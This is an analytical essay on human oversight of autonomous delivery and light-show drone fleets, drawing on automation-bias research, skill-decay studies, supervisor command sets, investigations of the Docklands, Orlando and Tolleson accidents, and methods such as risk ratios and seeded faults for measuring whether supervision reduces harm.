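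People whose software varied in reliability soon caught more than 80 percent of the malfunctions it missed. People whose software had constant reliability caught far fewer, and the gap widened as the sessions went on. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off without warning. The constant group improved but did not catch up. It made no significant difference whether the constant software caught 14 malfunctions or nine. The team had expected consistency to matter because of the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device early and that routine reinforces it.

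A supervisor whose software flies deliveries without trouble for weeks has good reason to form such a view. But the participants missed malfunctions while they were busy with other tasks, and Parasuraman and colleagues found that they detected failures very well when watching the gauges was their only task, however reliable the software was. In a simulated air traffic control task from 1989, people were also no worse at spotting conflicts when a computer aid occasionally failed to flag them than when they had no aid. A remote supervisor usually has other tasks, such as watching the weather and crewed traffic. She also meets failures far less often than Parasuraman's participants, who had at least two to catch every 10 minutes, so their detection rates can't be applied to her directly.

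### Following the software's mistakes

Complacency is a failure to check. Automation bias is a tendency to let an automated aid's advice replace one's own judgement. It leads to omission errors, in which the person does nothing because the software raised no alert, and commission errors, in which the person follows a wrong recommendation. Suppose the software recommends diverting a drone to a landing site that the supervisor's weather display shows under a storm. If she approves the diversion, she makes a commission error, even if she was watching the screen the whole time.

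In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention plays a central role in both. Experts are as susceptible to them as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. Teams can show automation bias too, so a second supervisor who sees the same recommendation may approve the same mistake.

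People can also rely on software too little, as the tired students did when they checked tank images. A company therefore learns little from the share of recommendations its supervisors accept. Supervisors who accept 99 percent may have checked every recommendation and found nearly all of them sound, or they may have checked none.

### When it is reasonable not to check

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that investigators who cite "complacency" blame the operator for missing a signal when the system's design may be at fault. Nobody can watch everything at once, and an operator who spends little time watching a part that hardly ever fails may be dividing her attention sensibly. She will miss some failures even if she does nothing wrong.

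A small calculation makes the argument concrete. Looking at an aircraft is worth the cost if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the look reveals a fault the software has missed while there is still time to act, L is the loss she would prevent, and c is the cost of looking. Suppose that one in 20 of the illustrative fleet's events raises no alert, so that a silent fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours. If it shows on the display for 30 seconds before it is too late to act, the chance that any one look coincides with it is about 1 in 12 million. At $60 an hour, a three-second look costs five cents.

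| Loss if nobody finds the fault | Value of one look | Worth five cents? |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.8 cents | No |
| $600,000 | 5 cents | Break-even |
| $10 million | 83 cents | Yes |

She is right not to look if the worst outcome is a wrecked drone and a damaged roof, but she should look much more often if the fault could kill someone.

She would hardly learn this from experience. Even if she spent every second on duty looking at one aircraft after another, she would find a silent fault about once in seven years. In most years she would find none, the same as a supervisor who never looked.

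How often she should check also depends on what else she could be doing. The company pays her whether she checks or not, so during a quiet hour checking takes only her attention. By this reasoning, she should check often when she has nothing else to do and less often when a light aircraft is approaching the fleet. This fits the finding that people monitor software well when they have no other task.

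An investigator could show that she was complacent only by showing that she checked less often than was optimal. According to SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety, the optimal rate is very difficult to define for this kind of monitoring. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts to define it for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The model scores each way of dividing attention, and in this simulation the best way was the same however reliable the software was. When applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people whose software was consistently and highly reliable monitored less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, which is hard to explain if they were growing complacent.

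Moray and Inagaki's argument can show that a supervisor is not to blame, but it does not make her oversight meaningful. If checking is so rarely worthwhile that a sensible person would stop, the company cannot rely on her to find faults that trigger no alarm. It needs better detection software, or evidence that the aircraft is safe enough without her.

### Better routine work and worse recovery

The more work the software does, the less prepared the person may be when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. DOA stands for "degree of automation", which rises as software takes over more stages of a task or does more within a stage. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

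Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, the team ranked the versions of the automation from least to most automated and correlated this ranking with people's performance. A correlation of +1 would mean that performance always improved with more automation, and −1 that it always worsened.

| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
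| Routine performance | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

The trade-off was steepest where the software went from analysing a situation to choosing a response. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. At least two of the six did not measure performance after a failure, so the −0.90 figure rests on at most four experiments.

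When a drone's battery is weak, software can show how many minutes of power are left and leave the decision to the supervisor. Software that picks a landing site and flies the drone there takes over that decision. Management by exception goes much further, because the supervisor chooses nothing until the software can't resolve a problem.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in realistic simulators, doubt that the effect holds for professionals doing complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. Two of those four concerned uncrewed aircraft. In one, routine performance got worse with more automation, and in the other it did not change. Neither found an effect on situation awareness, and neither measured how people coped when the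 automation failed, which is the half of the trade-off that matters most for oversight.

Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether automation can be ranked in levels. They cite a report for the FAA which found that several airlines had defined fixed levels for their crews and then dropped them, because pilots combine autopilot functions in many ways. A drone fleet would be just as hard to rank, since one company may fully automate route planning but leave the choice of an emergency landing site to the supervisor, and another may do the reverse.

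Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested how the degree of automation affected licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they reported that situation awareness rose with more automation, but the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The software helped the crews follow a procedure, but the failure was in a plant valve, not the software. The study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure. To test awareness, the researchers asked crews which readings mattered at a given moment, which a crew could answer without knowing whether a valve was open or closed. The study also had few crews, so it could have missed a real difference. The operators' own ratings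 of being out of the loop followed the pattern that the lumberjack effect predicts.

The objection about the valve matters most for drones, because a fleet can have either type of failure. If a motor fails and the software diagnoses it correctly, the nuclear study is the better comparison, and more automation may well help the supervisor. If the software has lost track of the aircraft's position and reports a normal flight, the laboratory experiments are a closer match. An operator most needs a person to catch this second type of failure. Wickens and colleagues themselves consider the effect in real workplaces an open question.

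Research on drivers has also produced mixed results. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe studies of cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. Some found that drivers' workload moved away from a suitable level, and others found that it was about the same as in manual driving. Their results also differ on how much more drivers look away from the road.

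### The hardest cases and the least practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the underlying problem in industrial plants where automation ran the process and operators were expected to take over in abnormal conditions. Designers who consider people unreliable automate every task they can and leave the rest to operators. The remaining tasks tend to be the hardest, and operators no longer do the easier work that used to keep them in practice. Bainbridge called these results ironies because the attempt to remove unreliable humans makes the system depend on them when conditions are worst.

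The argument fits drone fleets closely. Engineers can write a rule for a failed motor, so the software handles that failure. The supervisor gets the cases the engineers had no rule for, such as a drone whose two position sensors disagree while its planned landing site is blocked. If Bainbridge is right, better software makes these cases rarer but no easier, and the supervisors of the most reliable fleets need the most training.

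Airline pilots get much more practice with faults than drone supervisors do. In a talk reported by Aerospace America (2026), Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, said that something technical malfunctions on roughly 20 percent of normal commercial flights and that the pilots usually deal with it quietly. If a delivery takes 10 minutes, the illustrative fleet needs a human once in 30,000 deliveries. The comparison is rough, because many airliner malfunctions are minor and a drone's software would handle their equivalents itself. But pilots learn from those minor malfunctions how their aircraft behaves when something is wrong.

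Pritchett also criticised automation that cannot detect when it is reaching its limits and alert the supervisor, because the supervisor then has to wait for a failure and intervene in time, often in a situation she has rarely practised. Hobbs, the human-factors researcher, told Marchbank that an emergency after a long monotonous spell can startle a remote pilot. He suggested that control rooms with comfortable chairs and soft lighting may be wrong for the job.

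### Which skills airline pilots keep

Pilots who rely on automation lose some skills more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues studied how prolonged use of cockpit automation affects manual flying. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that 16 pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation, while the researchers recorded significant deviations from the correct speed, altitude or course. With the autopilot off, the pilots steered by instructions from the flight director, a computer guidance system. When that was also off, they had to work out where to steer from the basic instruments.

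*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots in a study led by Stephen Casner could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that the pilots had to build a mental picture of the flight and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work". He and his colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these cognitive skills only if they stay actively engaged while the automation flies.

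Prophet had found a similar difference in 1976. After a break from flying, pilots kept well-learned control skills, but within a few months they were much worse at recalling procedures, making calculations and keeping track of where they were.

Casner and colleagues tested only sixteen pilots, and did not test them both before and after years of automated flying. Some of them may never have been good at navigating without a map. The earlier work on breaks from flying makes a real decline in skill more likely, but it covers pilots who had stopped flying, not pilots who sat in the cockpit and watched.

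Short spells of automation seem harmless. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people alternate between doing a task by hand for 10 minutes and letting software do it for 10 minutes. Participants showed no lasting loss in performance when they took the task back. The risk comes from going months without practice, as supervisors normally do when their fleet works well.

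### Supervisors who never flew the aircraft

The term "skill decay" is slightly misleading for many remote supervisors because it implies that they once had the skill. A 747 captain learned to fly by hand before supervising an autopilot, but a supervisor of delivery drones may have had only a few weeks' training and may have no joystick. Manual control, which Casner's pilots retained best, is of little use to this supervisor, who needs skills closer to those the pilots found difficult.

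Her job depends mainly on three skills. The first is diagnosis. If a battery is draining too fast, she has to work out whether the cause is a bad cell, a headwind or a faulty sensor, because turning the drone round helps only if the cause is a headwind. The second is setting priorities. A drone with four minutes of power left can wait while she deals with one that has 25 seconds to avoid a light aircraft, even if the battery alert came first. Third, she has to know the automation's limits, as the Global Hawk pilot had to when the workstation froze.

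Routine flights teach a supervisor little about handling unusual conditions. She may see 100,000 successful landings without learning what the landing software does when the ground is covered in snow. After years on the job, she may therefore know normal operation thoroughly but be no better at handling emergencies than when she finished training. Her experience could even make her worse at handling them if it has taught her that the software is always right.

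Software that explains its actions could teach the supervisor more during ordinary work. Pritchett wants automation to announce what it is doing and why, and to describe its strategy in terms a busy operator can understand, much as one pilot tells another that he will slow down if they hit turbulence. A drone could report that it has rejected its usual landing site because it detected movement there. The supervisor would then learn how the software makes such choices before she has to correct one. With 20 aircraft, though, she would soon start ignoring constant explanations, so the software would have to explain only unusual choices.

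### What simulator training can preserve

Supervisors could make up for the rarity of real faults by practising failures in a simulator. If the supervisor in the illustrative fleet spent two hours a quarter in a simulator with 10 faults an hour, she would add 80 faults a year to the six she meets at work, using eight working hours. With six types of fault, she would practise each about 13 times a year, compared with seeing it about once at work. Spacing the sessions through the year also matters, because if people start to forget procedures within a few months, a single annual session would leave her out of practice for much of the year.

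The evidence that simulator refresher sessions preserve the right skills is mostly indirect. Airline pilots train in simulators regularly, yet those in Casner's study still had trouble with the cognitive side of manual flight. This suggests that a company can't assume supervisors who have completed a standard refresher course are competent at diagnosis. It doesn't prove that simulator training fails, because the pilots' sessions may have concentrated on other skills, and the pilots might have done worse without them.

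What people practise probably matters more than how long they practise. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that people who had experienced failures of an automated aid during training checked its advice more carefully afterwards. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included such training, so participants may have recovered poorly partly because they were unprepared for their first failure. A drone supervisor's training should include software failures, such as a false position or a bad recommendation, as well as broken motors and storms. It should also vary the signs of each fault, because otherwise she may only learn to recognise the exercise.

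Simulator practice is less likely to cure complacency, because the operator knows that faults are coming. She will check every recommendation during the session but may stop once she is back with a fleet that almost never goes wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey likewise concluded that practice does not overcome complacency. Training can improve how she responds to a fault, but whether she notices one on an ordinary shift depends more on how the alerts are designed and what else she has to do.

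## What the supervisor can command

A supervisor who notices a fault in time and understands it can still do only what her commands allow. When a fleet flies itself, those commands can be very few. Wing's pilots in the 2024 trial essentially had two, which were to pause further departures and to order a drone to land immediately. Most of the pilot actions that Adams and colleagues recorded in Wing's interface, such as looking up a drone or moving the map, changed only what the pilots saw.

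Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *NASA Study*, quote the US legal definition of operational control as authority over "initiating, conducting, or terminating a flight". A Wing pilot can keep a flight from starting or end it early, but the software conducts it.

### What each command can do

Zipline's pilots can override a flight path, and Skydio's police pilots can send a drone to a new call. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on a light show that went wrong, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), describes many more commands. The pilot could tell one drone or the whole swarm to hold position, return to the launch point or land directly below. The pilot could also fly drones manually with a hand controller, which had a switch that cut the motors.

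| Command | Problem it can address | Danger it can add | If the link is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause departures | A hazard to flights that have not started | Very little | Still works if each aircraft needs a release to take off |
| Hold or circle | A blocked landing site, or doubt about what is wrong | Uses up the battery | Only if the software starts it |
| Change the route | A storm or obstacle ahead | May lead into another aircraft's path | Not available |
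| Return | Bad weather, or a fault that leaves enough power to get home | A longer flight over people, and collisions if many return at once | Only if the software starts it |
| Land now | An aircraft that cannot safely get home | May come down on a road, in water or among people | Only if the software starts it |
| Fly manually | Failed automatic navigation | Takes the supervisor's attention from the other aircraft | Not available |
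| Cut the motors | An aircraft flying out of control | The aircraft falls | Only if the software does it |

The commands on this list change where or when the flight ends, but they don't repair anything. They work only if the aircraft can still carry them out. A drone needs enough lift to hold its position and enough battery to return, and it usually needs to know its location for both.

A command that is safe for one aircraft can also be dangerous when sent to many at once. The light-show drones had no sensors for avoiding one another, and the ATSB notes that returning the whole swarm at once would probably have caused collisions. Delivery drones on reserved routes are much further apart, but 20 of them arriving at one launch site would still have to take turns landing.

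Once the link fails, the aircraft does whatever its makers and operator chose beforehand. The light-show drones turned back automatically if they crossed a geofence, a boundary the crew had drawn on a map. If a drone did not get back inside, its motors shut down. This protects people outside the boundary only if the empty area around it is wide enough, which somebody has to arrange before take-off.

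### Stopping a fleet and saving one aircraft

A stop button works well against a slow hazard that threatens the whole fleet. Suppose each flight in the illustrative fleet lasts 10 minutes. To keep 20 aircraft in the air, two must take off every minute. If a storm is 20 minutes away and the supervisor pauses departures now, the last drone lands 10 minutes before the storm arrives. This takes one decision, which would take her no longer with 100 aircraft. If she notices the forecast five minutes late, 10 more drones will have left, or 50 with the larger fleet, but all of them can still land before the storm.

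The same button cannot help an aircraft that suddenly fails. In December 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed during tests in Oregon. According to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025), their lidar, which measures distance with laser light, misread rain as the ground, and the drones shut down their propellers more than 200 feet (61 metres) up. A fall from that height takes about three and a half seconds, ignoring air resistance. A pause would not have affected a drone already in the air, and an order to land would not have helped because the software already registered the drone as being on the ground.

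Investigators found, however, that a software update had made the sensors more sensitive to rain, so any drone with the same update could have failed in the same way as those two aircraft. Amazon stopped operations at two delivery sites in January. A fleet-wide stop can therefore be useful after a sudden failure, if someone recognises that other aircraft may share the cause.

"Stop" can also mean landing every drone at once, which is much riskier than pausing departures. If 5 percent of the possible landing spots are on roads and the software does not look for a better spot, landing 20 drones has a 64 percent chance of putting at least one on a road. With 100 drones, the chance is over 99 percent.

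The supervisor can pause departures on a suspicion, but she needs good evidence before she lands the fleet. The monitoring program in the earlier example raised about 300 alerts a year, of which 2 percent were real. If she paused departures for five minutes at every alert, they would be paused for about 25 of her 1,500 hours on duty. If she landed all 20 drones every time, about 300 would come down on roads in a year.

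### Authority for the software and responsibility for the human

In the talk reported by Aerospace America, Amy Pritchett argued that aviation rules and automation are poorly matched. A pilot can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but under FAA rules the pilot in command, even a remote one, remains responsible for the safety of the flight. Pritchett's "responsibility for the safe outcome" covers both responsibility and accountability as Lacher used those terms.

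Chancey and Politowicz draw on a 2016 paper by Pritchett and Raunak Bhattacharyya to explain that, in practice, the responsible human has to monitor the system that has the authority. A supervisor who answers for the software's decisions has to monitor them even if she has little power to change them.

Pritchett's argument assumes that the human can take authority back, which depends on the commands available. Suppose the software picks a landing site and the supervisor can see that it is full of people. If she can choose another site, she can overrule the decision. If her only command is "land now", she can make the drone land sooner, but it lands either where the software decides or wherever it is at the time. She then has formal authority over the flight but no control over the choice of landing site, which is the decision that matters here.

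Defenders of short command lists reply that fewer commands give people fewer ways to make mistakes. For example, a supervisor without a joystick can't steer a drone into a building. The four-hour experiment at MIT partly supports this, since the software tracked targets best when people left it alone. Pritchett has often heard the broader claim that aviation needs more autonomy because pilot error is common. She answers that pilots are present in every accident because they are on the aircraft trying to fix the problem. In just over half of accidents, something technical fails and the pilots can't resolve it, but accident statistics leave out the malfunctions they do resolve.

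Her answer is convincing for airliners, whose pilots have full controls and one aircraft to look after. It doesn't show that a supervisor of 20 drones would do equally well with a joystick. An operator may have good reason to withhold manual control from a supervisor who has never practised it, but the operator then can't count that supervisor as a safeguard against failures that only manual control could fix.

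Two of the accidents that test these arguments happened at light shows, which differ from deliveries. The crew loads every drone's path and timing in advance, and the drones fly very close together, with a planned minimum separation of about 1.5 metres at the Melbourne show, so holding or returning is riskier than for delivery drones. But the pilots stand nearby and can see the swarm directly.

### Docklands, July 2023

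On the evening of 14 July 2023, a crew launched 500 drones over Victoria Harbour in Docklands, Melbourne, and 427 of them ended up in the water. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed what happened from a recording of the control computer's screen and from security cameras.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot commands the launch |
| 18:30:35 | The screen shows a wind of 9.9 metres a second; the drones' limit is 8 |
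| 18:31:11 | The swarm leaves the launch area for the show area |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders a hold, but has not selected any drones |
| 18:31:48 | A second hold order reaches every drone still connected |
| 18:31:55 | The pilot notices a drone flying away, and the copilot later cuts its motors |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The computer loses contact with almost 400 drones |

The pilot could see drones out of position in the sky, and the screen showed error messages about them. The screen also showed the wind speed in the upper right corner, but neither pilot knew it was there. A software update had added the display, and the company had given no formal training on the new version. No alert sounded or appeared when the wind passed the limit. The pilot told investigators that they would probably have ended the show at that point if they had known about the reading.

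The order to hold position came 73 seconds after the wind reading had clearly passed the limit. By then the wind had reached more than twice the limit. The manufacturer found that the drones' motors could not keep them in place and also provide enough lift, so they sank. Most still appeared on the pilot's screen as holding when the computer lost contact, so the screen showed the command as working while it was failing.

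The other commands were not much better at that stage. A mass return would probably have caused collisions, and an order to land would have put the drones in the harbour. The pilot tried to bring back the drones with the most serious errors one at a time, but errors were appearing on hundreds of them.

A better time to order a landing was earlier, in the 36 seconds after the reading of 9.9 metres a second, when the swarm was still above the launch area. Landing then might have saved many of the drones, though some were already out of position and the ATSB did not establish how many would have landed safely. The company has since added several points in the launch sequence at which the pilot must decide whether to continue.

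The pilot could also have cancelled the show. The last wind reading on the ground, 13 minutes before launch, was 14 knots, against a limit of 15.6, and the pilot knew the wind was probably stronger higher up. The company's wind plan allowed the crew to send up a single drone to check the wind there, but the checklists did not mention this option and the pilot did not know about it. The pilot had spent much of the last half hour moving the show's flight path away from a boat's mast, an unfamiliar job that required another pilot's help over the phone.

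The pilot had full formal authority to cancel. But the harbour was closed to boats for only 15 minutes, the client was waiting, and the company's new chief executive had come to watch. The copilot, who said several times that conditions were suitable, was the company's chief remote pilot and outranked the pilot in command within the company. The ATSB concluded that pressure and a high workload had probably contributed to the decision to launch. Pritchett's mismatch is between a person and automation, but a similar one arose here between two people, because the pilot in command was responsible for the decision while a more senior colleague argued for launching.

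The accident also shows how much a command can depend on earlier decisions. Cutting a drone's motors is reasonable if nobody is underneath. The crew had left an estimated 47 to 54 metres between the boundary and a public jetty, although their own rules required 70. The ATSB calculated that they would have needed more than 100 metres in the wind that the drones met.

### Orlando, December 2024

At a light show over Lake Eola in Orlando on 21 December 2024, drones collided and fell, and one hit a child in the face and chest, seriously injuring the child. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes a crew short of time. About five of the 500 drones did not accept their launch data, and the whole fleet was not on the network until about five minutes before the show. The crew restarted the drones and removed two that still had problems.

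The systems on the remaining drones showed green, but nobody had sent the file with the final flight paths. The company later found that the show's position was rotated by 7 degrees, which put the boundary too close to the audience. The crew had also set the boundary to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre.

The layers of drones rose unevenly, which was the first visible sign of trouble. They then moved towards their first formation and collided. The preliminary report gives no times for these events, so it is unclear whether the pilot had a few seconds to react or longer. It mentions no stop command before the collisions.

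Afterwards, the pilot watched the remaining drones and their data and considered pausing the show. The command was available, but he decided it was safer to let the drones finish, given the steps needed to pause the show and recover them, and the paths they were due to fly. They landed without further trouble. His judgement may have been right, but the preliminary report contains only his account and does not assess it.

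Orlando and Docklands partly support the case for limiting what people can do. In Orlando, software could have blocked the launch until every drone had its final flight path. At Docklands, where the wind reading appeared only once a drone was flying, software could have kept the swarm from moving off when the reading passed the limit. It could also have stopped the Docklands pilot from raising the show to 126 metres, above the permitted 120. These restrictions would all apply to starting or continuing a flight. Neither accident began because a pilot misused a command to hold, return or land, so neither gives a reason to take those commands away.

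The Orlando report was preliminary and gave no probable cause. It did not establish whether a quicker way to pause would have helped, or whether anyone could have protected the child once the drones had taken off.

### Tolleson, October 2025

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. Nobody was hurt. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site, republishes the NTSB's factual account of the first collision. Amazon's ground crews normally checked the surrounding area for obstacles in the morning and around midday. That day they finished the morning check at about 6:58, and the crane went up between 7:30 and 8:00. The first drone left the delivery site at 9:47:24, and its data stopped at 9:49:03, when it was about 150 feet (46 metres) from the crane.

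The NTSB Reports (2025) record of the second collision shows that the next drone departed at 9:56:25, more than seven minutes after the first drone's data stopped. It flew a similar path and began to drop beside the crane 99 seconds later.

A supervisor would have had little chance of saving the first drone unless something had alerted her to the crane. She would have had more time to save the second, because a fixed obstacle on a shared route threatens drones one after another. If the loss of the first drone had triggered an alert, she could have kept the second on the ground by pausing departures at any time in the next seven minutes. Even after it took off, she might have saved it by quickly ordering it to hold or turn back.

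Neither record mentions the remote supervisor. They do not state what the control room could see, whether an alert appeared when the first drone went silent, what commands were available, whether anyone used them, or whether one person was responsible for both flights. The published facts fit two explanations. The software may have released the second drone automatically, in which case the pilot in command was responsible for a departure that they may not have known was dangerous. Or a person may have known that the first drone was missing and let the second one go, in which case more commands would not have helped.

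Bloomberg's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025) reports that Amazon paused deliveries in the Phoenix area after the collisions and said the next day that it would resume them that Friday. AVBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane* quotes the company's conclusion that there "wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them". Amazon planned to change its procedures to account for moving obstacles. Better checks for cranes might have prevented both collisions, but they would not explain why a drone could leave on much the same route seven minutes after another had disappeared, which is where an investigation of human oversight would have to start.

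Two later incidents could add to this evidence. The ATSB opened an investigation into the loss of 89 drones at a light show over Sydney Harbour on 25 May 2026, and planned to interview those involved and review video and flight data (ATSB, 2026). The FAA is investigating another MK30 incident, in Waco, Texas, but the magazine FLYING reports that the NTSB will not. Without an NTSB report, the public may never learn what the supervisor saw or could have done.

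## How to measure whether oversight still works

A supervisor can be attentive, well trained and quick without reducing how often the fleet causes harm. To find out whether she reduces it, an operator has to compare the estimated likelihood of harm when she is supervising with the likelihood under the same automation alone.

### Harm with and without the supervisor

Aviation engineers already make this kind of comparison for collision avoidance by calculating a risk ratio, the chance of harm with a safeguard divided by the chance without it. A ratio of 0.5 means the safeguard halves the risk, and a ratio of 1 means it has no effect. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), a study by an FAA-funded research alliance, applied the method to human eyesight. Pilots of light aircraft wore eye-tracking glasses while other aircraft approached or overtook them. The researchers used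 137 pilots' performance to model how well people spot traffic, then simulated thousands of encounters. They suggest that a drone's avoidance system should be at least as safe as two pilots who must see each other without electronic help.

An operator could test supervisors by running the same simulated emergencies twice, once with a supervisor at the desk and once with nobody responding. The second run has to include everything the automation does by itself. *Automation Enabling Multiple UAS at the Same Time (Safely and Legally)* (Ljungren and McLaughlin, 2024) describes small drones that automatically return to a safe landing site when the battery runs low. A supervisor who orders the return a few seconds earlier appears to have handled the emergency, but the drone would have gone back anyway.

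### A chain of four probabilities

Consider only the emergencies that would end in harm if the automation were alone. To prevent the harm, the supervisor has to notice the problem, understand it and act in time, and her command has to work. Her chance of success is

P(notice) × P(understand | notice) × P(act in time | understand) × P(command works | act in time)

where the bar means "given". Each probability applies only to the cases that got through the step before it. In an invented example, the numbers might be as follows.

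| Step | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the problem | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Understands it | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Acts in time | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Command works | 0.9 | 0.29 |

The four probabilities in the table average 0.75, but the supervisor prevents harm in only 29 percent of these emergencies. The risk ratio is 0.71 before counting any mistakes she makes. Giving her more time would help most. If she had enough time in three-quarters of cases instead of half, her chance of success would rise to 43 percent, while a command that always worked would raise it only to 32 percent.

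The operator has to measure each step under the right conditions. If an instructor points out a fault and then times the response, the result applies only to supervisors who already know something is wrong. A supervisor who has to find the fault herself may use up half the time budget before she notices it.

### Different limits for different emergencies

A larger fleet mainly makes the supervisor less likely to notice a fault that raises no alert, and less likely to act in time when several aircraft need her at once. It could improve or worsen her understanding, and it usually has little effect on whether a command works.

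Suppose that a regulator requires at least a 25 percent chance of success in each type of emergency, and that the probabilities of success for the steps unaffected by fleet size multiply to 0.6. The largest permissible fleet then depends on the type of emergency.

| Emergency | What fleet size (N) changes | Largest fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss of lift at 120 metres | Nothing, as she can't act in time even with one aircraft | None |
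| Fault without an alert, visible for 30 seconds | She can look at 10 aircraft in that time, so her chance of noticing is 10/N | 24 |
| Storm, with 12 minutes to recall aircraft one by one | She can recall 24, so the chance for each aircraft is 24/N | 57 |
| Storm, with one command that pauses all departures | Nothing | No limit from this calculation |

With 40 aircraft, the same supervisor on the same shift would meet the requirement for both kinds of storm but not for the silent fault. Even with the same supervisor, a better alert could raise the limit of 24, and a button that recalls the whole fleet could raise the limit of 57, so no single ratio can separate meaningful from nominal oversight. A regulator that approves 1:40 needs to state which emergencies it expects the supervisor to handle.

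### Harm from mistaken interventions

In the illustrative fleet, six events a year need a human. If all six would otherwise end in harm, a supervisor with a 29 percent chance of success prevents about 1.7 accidents a year. The supervisor can also cause harm that the automation alone would not have caused.

The monitoring program described earlier also raises 300 false alerts a year. Suppose she responds to 5 percent of them by immediately landing a healthy drone, and 5 percent of those landings end on a road. That adds 0.75 accidents a year, so she prevents a net total of about one accident a year, and the risk ratio rises from 0.71 to 0.84. If she responded this way to more than about 12 percent of false alerts, the fleet would be safer without her.

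This calculation counts every accident as equally bad. A real assessment would weight them, since a crash on an empty road at night matters less than one into a crowd. It would also have to include cases where the supervisor overrules software that was handling a problem well.

### Useful to the fleet but unfair to blame

An operator deciding whether to employ a supervisor needs a different standard from an investigator deciding whether to hold her responsible for a crash. A 29 percent chance of preventing harm may be well worth her salary, provided that her mistakes don't cancel out the benefit. But even a supervisor who does her job as well as anyone could expect will fail in the other 71 percent of these emergencies.

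When even diligent supervisors usually fail, a supervisor's failure is very weak evidence that she did anything wrong. Suppose one supervisor in 10 pays no attention and always fails, while the other nine are diligent and fail 71 percent of the time. After a crash, the probability that the supervisor on duty was the inattentive one rises only from 10 to 13.5 percent. If diligent supervisors failed just 5 percent of the time, it would rise to 69 percent. Holding a person responsible for an outcome makes sense only when diligence would probably have changed it.

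An investigator should also judge the supervisor by her chance of success in the emergency she actually faced, not by the average. If a loud alert gave her four minutes' warning of a low battery and her commands worked, she may have had a 95 percent chance, and ignoring the alert would be hard to excuse even though the fleet's average was 29 percent.

Measurement cannot settle how good a chance a supervisor must have had of preventing an accident before it is fair to blame her for it, because that is a moral judgement. But an operator should not use evidence that supervisors reduce risk across the fleet as evidence that each of them had a fair chance.

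### Seeded faults

Real emergencies are too rare to estimate these probabilities from, so an operator would have to add simulated faults to ordinary shifts without warning. The safest way would probably be to simulate the fault in an extra aircraft that exists only on the display, so that an order to land it can't bring down a real one. The software should remove the simulated aircraft at once if a real one needs attention.

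Many airports already test security screeners this way. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system reveals that it was a test, and the screener checks the bag again without the false image. The system records every hit and miss, and the European Union requires extra training for screeners who score too low.

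In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the projected images were also more likely to find the real items, so the scores measure a relevant skill.

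But the scores were too high. Screeners found 79 percent of the items in the covert tests and a larger share of the projected images. Earlier research at an international airport had found that about a third of such images looked unrealistic. The average score also rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not determine whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images. A drone supervisor could likewise learn that when a battery reading drops from 60 to 10 percent in one step, it is always a test. Seeded faults would have to develop as real ones do, and the operator would have to keep replacing them.

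The airport's data also lacked a usable false-alarm rate, so a screener could have scored well by flagging everything. An operator testing supervisors should record how often they recall healthy aircraft, because those recalls reduce the benefit of supervision.

### How many faults a test needs

When a supervisor handles every fault in a test, the result is stronger evidence of reliability if the test included more faults. A supervisor who handles 90 percent of faults has a probability of 0.9ⁿ of handling n independent faults without a miss, which is 5.2 percent for 28 faults and 4.7 percent for 29. It therefore takes 29 successes in a row to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a supervisor is at least 90 percent reliable. If she misses one fault, the same conclusion requires 45 successes in 46.

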